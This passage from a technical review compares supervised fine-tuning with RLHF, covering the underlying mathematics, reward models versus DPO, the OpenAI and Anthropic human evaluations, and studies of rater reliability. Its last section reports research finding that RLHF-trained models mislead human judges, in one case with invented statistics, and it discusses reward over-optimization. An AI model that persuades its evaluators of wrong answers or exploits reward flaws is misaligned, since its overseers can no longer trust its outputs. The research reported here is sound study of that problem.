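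Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of answer $y$ fastest. With $y^*$ for the demonstration, the SFT update has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled answer matches the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only exact copies and divides that reward by the copy's probability. A policy that gives the demonstration a probability of 0.0001 would sample it once in 10,000 tries on average, but the division makes that one success count 10,000 times as much. These two factors cancel, so the update doesn't become weaker when the answer is rare. In practice, SFT requires no sampling because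 the demonstration is already in the dataset.

The same division has a drawback. *GFT* (2026) describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to overfit to this division, because it makes the least expected parts of a demonstration cause the largest updates. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss for each token by the probability the model currently gives that token. They compared it with ordinary SFT on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, averaging accuracy over five tests.

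| Base model | Before training | After SFT | After dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The gains fit the theory, but removing the division also brings back the problem of rare answers, because a token with a probability of 0.0001 now has almost no effect on training. That may be why the extra gain over SFT was large for the Qwen models, which were already fairly good at mathematics, and only 1.4 points for the smaller Llama model. Ordinary SFT is still better for teaching a model something it would hardly ever do by itself.

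Other papers express the equivalence differently. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset where every token has an advantage of 1. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT implicitly learns a reward for each token as well as a policy. They extracted this reward from SFT models and used it for further reinforcement learning, which produced models that beat the originals on instruction-following benchmarks. Such results have encouraged training systems that build both methods on one objective. The methods still aren't interchangeable, because a reward for exact copies lacks the information that human comparisons provide about which of two new answers people would prefer.

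### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

The two methods also measure distance from their targets in opposite directions. A KL divergence depends on which of the two distributions supplies the samples. SFT draws its samples from the demonstrations and so minimizes the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right]$$

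Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta]$, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the data, so the model has to cover every demonstration. RLHF with a KL penalty samples from the policy and minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*]$, where $\pi^*$ is an ideal policy that favors high-reward answers. The reverse KL is large when the policy produces answers that are very unlikely under $\pi^*$, but it can stay small when the policy leaves out some good answers.

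In an invented example, the target assigns probability 0.001 to a bad answer and splits the rest evenly between two good ones. Neither of the two available policies matches it exactly.

| Policy | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

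Forward KL favors the spread-out policy, which gives a bad answer 30% of the time. Reverse KL favors the concentrated one, which is nearly always right but almost never gives one particular good answer. This supports using RLHF to remove poor answers, but also suggests that doing so reduces variety. The contrast only matters when the policy can't match its target, because both measures are zero for a perfect match. Lambert adds that the usual intuition is a poor guide to what a model forgets in training, because it assumes a policy with a single peak, and language models have many.

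A separate argument is that SFT trains the model only to continue text from demonstrations, while in use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare SFT to behavior cloning, the imitation of an expert's actions, where small errors compound because they lead to situations the expert never faced.

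Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each token and, in the worst case, every token after that mistake is also bad. A 100-token answer will contain about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 200-token answer about 19, nearly four times as many. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the whole answer itself, so the reward reflects the consequences of its early mistakes.

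*GUI-Libra* (2026) proves a similar bound for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The probability of completing a task is at least

$$1 - H \cdot C \cdot e$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $e$ is the rate of invalid actions in situations from the demonstrations, and $C$ measures how much more often the agent meets some situations than the demonstrators did. With 10 steps and 2% invalid actions, the guarantee is 80% if $C$ is 1 and only 40% if $C$ is 3. The bound doesn't apply at all if the agent reaches situations that are missing from the demonstrations.

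This reasoning applies less clearly to ordinary answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that training on one's own mistakes normally helps because the learner finds out how to recover from them. A language model cannot delete a bad token. Models that reason at length can write a correction, so the objection is weaker for them. For a short answer, the benefit would have to come mainly from making the first mistake rarer. Imitation may also teach a model to guess at facts it doesn't know, even if the model never departs from the demonstrations.

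### The best policy under a KL penalty

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ has an exact formula, which follows from the RLHF objective. For one prompt, that objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Taking $-\beta$ outside and combining the remaining terms gives

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\!\big( \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \big) \right]$$

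The weights $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to maximize then becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term is the same for every policy. The first is never above zero, and equals zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, in which the probability of each answer is the SFT model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

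Suppose three possible answers have SFT probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities of the best policy.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| SFT model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 10$ | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
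| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 |

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always gave answer C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. That is worse than the unchanged SFT model, which scores 0.70. The best policy scores 1.03.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of new evidence. The SFT model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief, or posterior. A smaller $\beta$ makes the evidence stronger. Reinforcement learning searches for the model closest to this posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the mathematics is the same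 as for variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors. Because the posterior is fixed in advance, one can also approximate it without training, for instance by sampling many answers from the SFT model and discarding those that score badly.

Like a hypothesis with a Bayesian prior of zero, an answer with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero, because zero times any multiplier is zero. Real language models give every answer some probability, but very unlikely answers are nearly as hard to recover. Suppose an answer has an SFT probability of 0.01% and a reward 2 points above all others. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives it a probability of only 0.07%. Raising that to 50% would require lowering $\beta$ to 0.22. If the SFT probability were 5%, lowering $\beta$ to 0.68 would be enough. SFT therefore affects which policy is best, as well as how easily training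 can find it.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They concede that one may want only the best output for tasks such as translation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. Because reinforcement learning without a KL penalty causes collapse, while other methods that match a target distribution work well, they credit RLHF's success to distribution matching rather than reward maximization.

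Later practice complicates that conclusion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. According to Lambert, the recent GLM-5 and Kimi models use no KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In one recipe Lambert worked on for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the team removed it. Lambert notes that policies are much less able to exploit rewards checked by a program than rewards from a reward model. These recipes show that reinforcement learning can succeed without the penalty when the reward is reliable, but they don't establish that RLHF can.

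### When the reward or the training falls short

The formula gives the best policy according to the reward model's scores, but those scores may not match what people want. If the reward model in the example wrongly gave answer A a score of 3 instead of 0, the best policy would choose A 81% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 54% at $\beta = 10$, compared with 50% in the SFT model. A strong penalty limits both the damage from wrong scores and the benefit from correct ones. The theory therefore predicts over-optimization, the failure that occurs when training pushes a policy too far towards a flawed reward.

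There may also be no single correct reward to learn. Korbak and colleagues cite 72% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers. Swamy and colleagues add that the combined preferences of many raters may favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can represent that pattern, so the Bradley–Terry model must get at least one comparison wrong.

Training also stops well short of the ideal policy. The Bayesian reading describes the policy that training would reach if it converged, and the network may be unable to represent the posterior exactly. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticize earlier theory for treating policy training as an exact maximization and for assuming that the data cover all relevant cases. They analyze gradual training on a limited set of prompts and prove that the part of the error due to limited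 data shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so quadrupling the prompts halves it. But they assume that the true reward is available and has a simple linear form, so their analysis leaves out the errors of a learned reward model.

### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

Fitting a reward model to human comparisons adds no human judgment, and neither does scoring new answers with it. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should then work at least as well as training it with reinforcement learning against the reward model.

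Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training have the same solution if training is exact and if the reward models and policies under consideration correspond one to one. The result holds for any amount of data. But in practice, methods that train on the policy's new answers usually do better, and the researchers investigate why.

The experiments compared two ways of training Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. The direct method ran DPO on human comparisons of summaries. The two-stage method trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Because both methods used DPO, only the training pairs differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher. It also improved a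 policy that had already gone through DPO, without any new human data.

The researchers considered five existing or plausible explanations and found each one insufficient.

| Proposed explanation | Why Swamy and colleagues found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Direct training fails to stay near the SFT model | Both versions used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained |
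| Extra samples make training easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data | The two-stage method still helped when all the data came from the SFT model |
| Reward models work better on unfamiliar answers | They do, but they were already more accurate on familiar ones, which also needs explaining |

"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" explains reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO by arguing that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a Sudoku solution, for example, is much faster than finding it. If a simple rule can recognize good summaries, a reward model can learn that rule from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies, which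 is a harder learning problem with limited data. Rewards and their best policies still correspond one to one, but getting from a reward to its best policy takes a whole reinforcement learning run.

Several results support the explanation that reinforcement learning helps because checking an output is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The researchers also predicted that the advantage of reinforcement learning would disappear on tasks where checking is no easier than writing. When they limited summaries to two words, reinforcement learning added about 1 percentage point at most. When they scored summaries by word overlap with a hidden reference text, it added nothing.

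The results of these two tests are suggestive but could have other explanations. Any method has little room to improve a two-word summary. In the overlap test, the reward model never saw the reference text for a new prompt, so it may have been inaccurate. The authors say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. The study used human comparisons, but with DPO instead of PPO and a language model as judge, so it is more relevant to RLHF's use of a reward model than to PPO.

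Swamy and colleagues argue that learning the reward implicit in a DPO policy is as hard as learning to write good answers. A later paper, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), challenges this claim. It describes models trained to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, a task where answers are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, yet the model did not generate a single correct route. Learning to check therefore did not require learning to generate. The paper concludes that implicit rewards often do worse than ordinary reward models because they depend too much on exact wording, and it reports that paraphrasing or translating the answers hurt them more. The result still leaves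 a role for the second stage, since a policy's implicit reward can be accurate even when the policy cannot produce a correct answer.

There is also a statistical argument for checking. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarizes a theorem by Setlur and colleagues on imitating experts who solve problems in different ways. Under the theorem, quadrupling the data halves the shortfall from imitation and cuts the shortfall from using a learned checker to a quarter.

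Other studies confirm the gap between the two approaches but don't settle its cause. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO on newly generated answers scored 56.6% higher on AlpacaEval than DPO on a fixed dataset. Generating new answers only occasionally worked about as well as doing so at every step. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge computer code, the advantage of GRPO over DPO on fixed data shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. Those rewards were program-checked, so the trend may not hold for human feedback. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the gap Swamy and colleagues measured on small models is as large for today's biggest ones.

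## Human comparisons of models before and after each stage

People can judge a training stage directly by comparing a model's answers before and after it. The case for adding RLHF to SFT initially rested on two OpenAI studies of this kind, from 2020 and 2022. Both relied on human raters and used PPO for the reinforcement learning, so they tested RLHF in the strict sense.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

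Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Many posters add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary of their own post, and these summaries served as the demonstrations for SFT. To limit variation in summary length, the researchers kept only the 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They set aside about 5% of these for evaluation.

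About 80 contractors then compared pairs of summaries, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read it and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how clearly. The team trained a reward model on these choices and ran PPO for a million episodes, starting from the SFT model.

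Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. The RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size won 43%. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters won 70%. Labelers therefore usually preferred the RLHF summaries to the posters' summaries, which were the demonstrations in the first stage. One would expect this if people can recognize better writing than the demonstrations contain. But Reddit users are not professional summarizers, and OpenAI's article *Learning to summarize with human feedback* says the models probably fell short of human-level performance.

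Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models learned to write close to the maximum length, which accounted for some of their gain. Adjusting statistically for length lowered the larger model's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales: coverage of the important points, accuracy (whether the post supports the summary's statements), coherence (how easily the summary reads on its own) and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Coherence was high for every model, so RLHF had little room to improve it. Labelers gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of those written by the posters.

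PPO may not have been essential to this gain. The team also drew many summaries from an SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. At the same average reward, labelers found summaries chosen this way about as good as those from PPO. This suggests that the SFT model could already write summaries of that quality, and that PPO trained it to do so routinely.

Too much optimization against the reward model made the summaries worse. OpenAI trained several policies with an earlier reward model, using different KL penalties, and had labelers judge each one. As optimization increased, quality first rose and then fell, until higher reward-model scores corresponded to lower human preference. One over-optimized summary, of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to try gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The two final policies had KL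 divergences of 14 and 18 from their SFT models, compared with 250 for one of the degraded policies.

### From Reddit to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues then had the Reddit-trained models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
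| Base model, 6.7 billion parameters, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model scored 0.84 points above the SFT model trained on the same Reddit posts. Its summaries were 48 characters longer, and ratings rose with length by 0.38 points per 100 characters for the SFT model and 0.87 for the RLHF model. Length would therefore account for about 0.2 to 0.4 points of the difference. SFT on Reddit posts did not improve on the prompted base model at this size, so the gain on news came from RLHF. For the smaller models, SFT raised the score slightly, from 4.11 to 4.26, and RLHF raised it to 4.86.

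The RLHF model came close to the reference summaries, but these were a low standard, since labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to them. The researchers examined 20 cases in which that preference was strong. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it added information not in the article.

### The InstructGPT comparisons

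Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the range of requests OpenAI's customers sent. Their main test used prompts from customers whose data was not included in training. In a related sample of customer prompts, about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering.

The team compared every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the range. A much weaker or stronger baseline would have pushed most win rates towards 100% or 0%, hiding the differences between models. This baseline also makes the second stage easy to assess, since any win rate above 50% is an improvement on the largest SFT model.

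Labelers liked the PPO models' outputs best, followed by those of the SFT models, GPT-3 with a prompt containing worked examples, and plain GPT-3. To find a strong prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. Adding pretraining text to PPO training, as in the main InstructGPT models, made little difference to labelers' preferences.

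The table gives InstructGPT's win rates against five baselines, with 95% confidence intervals. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT's win rate | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | SFT and RLHF together |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% | Both stages, compared with prompting |
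| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | Mainly RLHF |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | Both stages, compared with SFT on academic tasks |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | Both stages, compared with SFT on academic tasks |

The paper's headline figures, 85% and 71%, compare InstructGPT with models that had undergone neither SFT nor RLHF. So does the finding that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. For RLHF alone, the introduction reports that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of "our baseline" 73.4% of the time, and the methods section identifies that baseline as the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT began from a different SFT run than the baseline.

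Subtracting 73.4 from 85 also does not give the contribution of SFT, because win rates are not additive. The Bradley–Terry formula can combine win rates from successive comparisons, but its prediction does not match the FLAN results. The SFT model beat the FLAN model in 70.2% of comparisons, and InstructGPT beat the SFT model in 73.4%. From these rates, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model in 87% of comparisons, but it won only 78% when the two were compared directly.

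InstructGPT's win rate against prompted GPT-3 is also statistically indistinguishable from its win rate against the SFT model. The SFT model ranks above prompted GPT-3, but the direct comparisons give no sign that it was harder to beat. For these prompts, the evidence that RLHF improved on SFT is clearer than the evidence that SFT improved on a good prompt.

The SFT data also mattered, since the SFT model, trained on about 13,000 prompts like those in the test, beat the models fine-tuned on much larger sets of academic examples. Labelers also marked specific faults, and found that the PPO models attempted the right task and obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and made up information less often.

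### How the prompts and raters affect the result

The main test used prompts written for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, many of which were text to continue rather than instructions. The results were similar, although the main InstructGPT models did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

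The ranking changed with a different kind of prompt. The team took 1,729 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring offensive text, and asked labelers to rate and rank completions from three models with 175 billion parameters. The SFT model wrote the least toxic text, but its completions followed least naturally from the openings, and labelers ranked it last, below GPT-3. The researchers suspected that its completions were very short or degenerate. Win rates therefore depend on the prompts used, and SFT does not improve on the base model for every kind of prompt.

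The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, which limits how high a win rate can go. If each rater independently picks the better answer with the same probability, 72.6% agreement implies a probability of about 84%. A model that was better on every prompt, by a typical margin, would therefore win about 84% of comparisons. This makes the 73.4% win rate over SFT a stronger result than it would be if raters always agreed.

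RLHF trains a model to satisfy its labelers, so the model might satisfy only those people. To check, the InstructGPT team hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The team also split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%.

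These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of a few labelers. However, the new raters, though hired without the screening test, came from the same two companies as the old ones. OpenAI acknowledged that broader groups needed more study. The customers who wrote the prompts did not rate the answers, so labelers had to guess what each customer wanted.

### Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

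In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test at Anthropic, but without an SFT stage on demonstrations. They started from a 52-billion-parameter model that had gone through context distillation, which trains a model to respond as though a fixed set of sample conversations preceded every request. They describe this as much closer to prompting than to SFT. Their results therefore cannot show what RLHF adds to SFT, but they show that RLHF can produce a useful assistant without a separate stage of training on human-written demonstrations. The researchers considered only collecting feedback, the reward model and reinforcement learning essential.

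Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The training data came in three parts:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, usually 16, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
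| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The team converted the crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and 200 points means 76%. Crowdworkers rated the RLHF models above the context-distilled one, and models trained with the weekly updates did better still. Those models had also learned from more data, but a further experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported the same conclusion. Models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

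Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. The ratings were noisier than OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues had agreed with their labelers on 77% of a sample of comparisons.

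*Llama 2* gives results for each version from the first SFT model to the fifth RLHF model, but these come from Meta's reward models and GPT-4 rather than human raters. In each round, Meta's annotators saw answers from both the new and the previous model, as a check that quality had not declined. The main human evaluation compared Meta's models with other companies' models on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt, so it measures the whole training process and not the step from SFT to RLHF.

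In that evaluation, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Leaving out ties, it won 53%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60%. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about progress curves based on model judges. The human evaluation was also limited because it included no coding or reasoning prompts and raters judged only the last reply in each conversation.

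More recent stage-by-stage results often lack human raters too. DeepSeek's scores for R1 came from automatic tests and model judges, and Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. The main human comparisons of SFT and RLHF date from 2020 and 2022 and used models far weaker than current ones. They don't measure how large a difference people would notice between the SFT and RLHF versions of a 2026 model.

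### Unequal data, computation and tuning

A before-and-after comparison needs a starting model that has not been through the training stage being tested. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, from March 2025, used Llama-7B because Meta had not applied RLHF to it. Even with such a starting model, the later model differs from the earlier one in more than its training method.

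In the Reddit study, the SFT model learned from summaries that posters had written for their own purposes, while the RLHF model also learned from thousands of hours of judgments by trained labelers. The final raters applied the same standards as those labelers. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have required spending similar labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. Their result shows that adding the labelers' judgments helped, but not that paying for judgments was a better use of the money than paying for more or better demonstrations.

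InstructGPT has a similar imbalance. Customers supplied about 11% of the prompts for SFT but all of those for PPO, and the test prompts also came from customers. The demonstrations for contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts. The SFT model may therefore have learned to answer more briefly than customers wanted. Longer demonstrations might have fixed this without reinforcement learning.

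The second stage also used more computation. For InstructGPT, PPO took about 12 times as much as SFT. In the Reddit study, SFT made a single pass over the data, while reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. But extra computation might not have helped SFT, since InstructGPT's SFT baseline had already made 16 passes over its demonstrations.

Poorly tuned SFT baselines are a less likely explanation. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for the largest SFT model and searched for the best number of passes over the training data. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for each SFT model. They mistakenly trained their SFT baselines at lower numerical precision than the RLHF models, but estimated that fixing this would have helped less than making the baselines 20% larger. That is a small effect compared with the result that an RLHF model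 beat an SFT model ten times its size.

Sampling settings can also favor one model over another. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic turned off top-p sampling, which stops a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, because their RLHF models gave better replies without it. They also turned it off for the context-distilled models, which may have done better with it on. A fairer test would use the best setting for each model.

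## Studies of whether raters' preferences measure quality

OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, but this supports the claim that InstructGPT makes fewer errors only if raters notice errors and mark answers down for them. Several teams have tested whether raters do this by having people judge answers whose accuracy the researchers could check independently. Raters miss many factual errors, and they can rate an answer higher because it is confidently worded, agrees with the user or is long. The size of these effects varies considerably between datasets, and one of the best-known experiments has serious flaws.

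### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly from four language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt contained lowered it much less.

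In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The table shows how often each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated prompt: crowdworkers | Misstated prompt: researchers |
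|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles for accuracy in exactly the reverse of the correct order. They found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative texts, which actually had the most. A developer who relied on their judgments would have chosen the least accurate style. The researchers admit that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. Taking the most common of several judgments may also have widened the gap, because an error that only one rater found would not count.

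These crowdworkers' overall impression of a response seems to have influenced their judgment of its factual accuracy, even though accuracy was a separate question and the instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. When shown a response that belonged to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although its truth did not depend on the prompt.

Asking separate questions still helped somewhat, because raters' overall scores followed the errors more closely when they checked for errors first. Screening raters doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), annotators had to pass a qualification test before looking for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement on whether a summary contained any error was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors that distorted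 the source text, it was only 0.19.

Hosking and colleagues also found that rated assertiveness and rated quality were strongly correlated (0.68). Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. That fits the idea that RLHF rewards confidence, but the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

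### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

A more direct test is to train a model with RLHF and see whether people become worse at judging it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT, then PPO.

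The team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the arguments, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges evaluated both model versions' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written each answer. They had 3 minutes per argument and 10 minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The last two columns of the table cover questions that both versions got wrong.

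| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

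Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The programming reward imitated people who check a program with a few easy tests, and it used no reward model, so the programming row is close to RLHF but not strictly RLHF.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, raters' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Raters put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for both versions. In one case, the RLHF model's argument for an answer about open-access journals included invented economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing.

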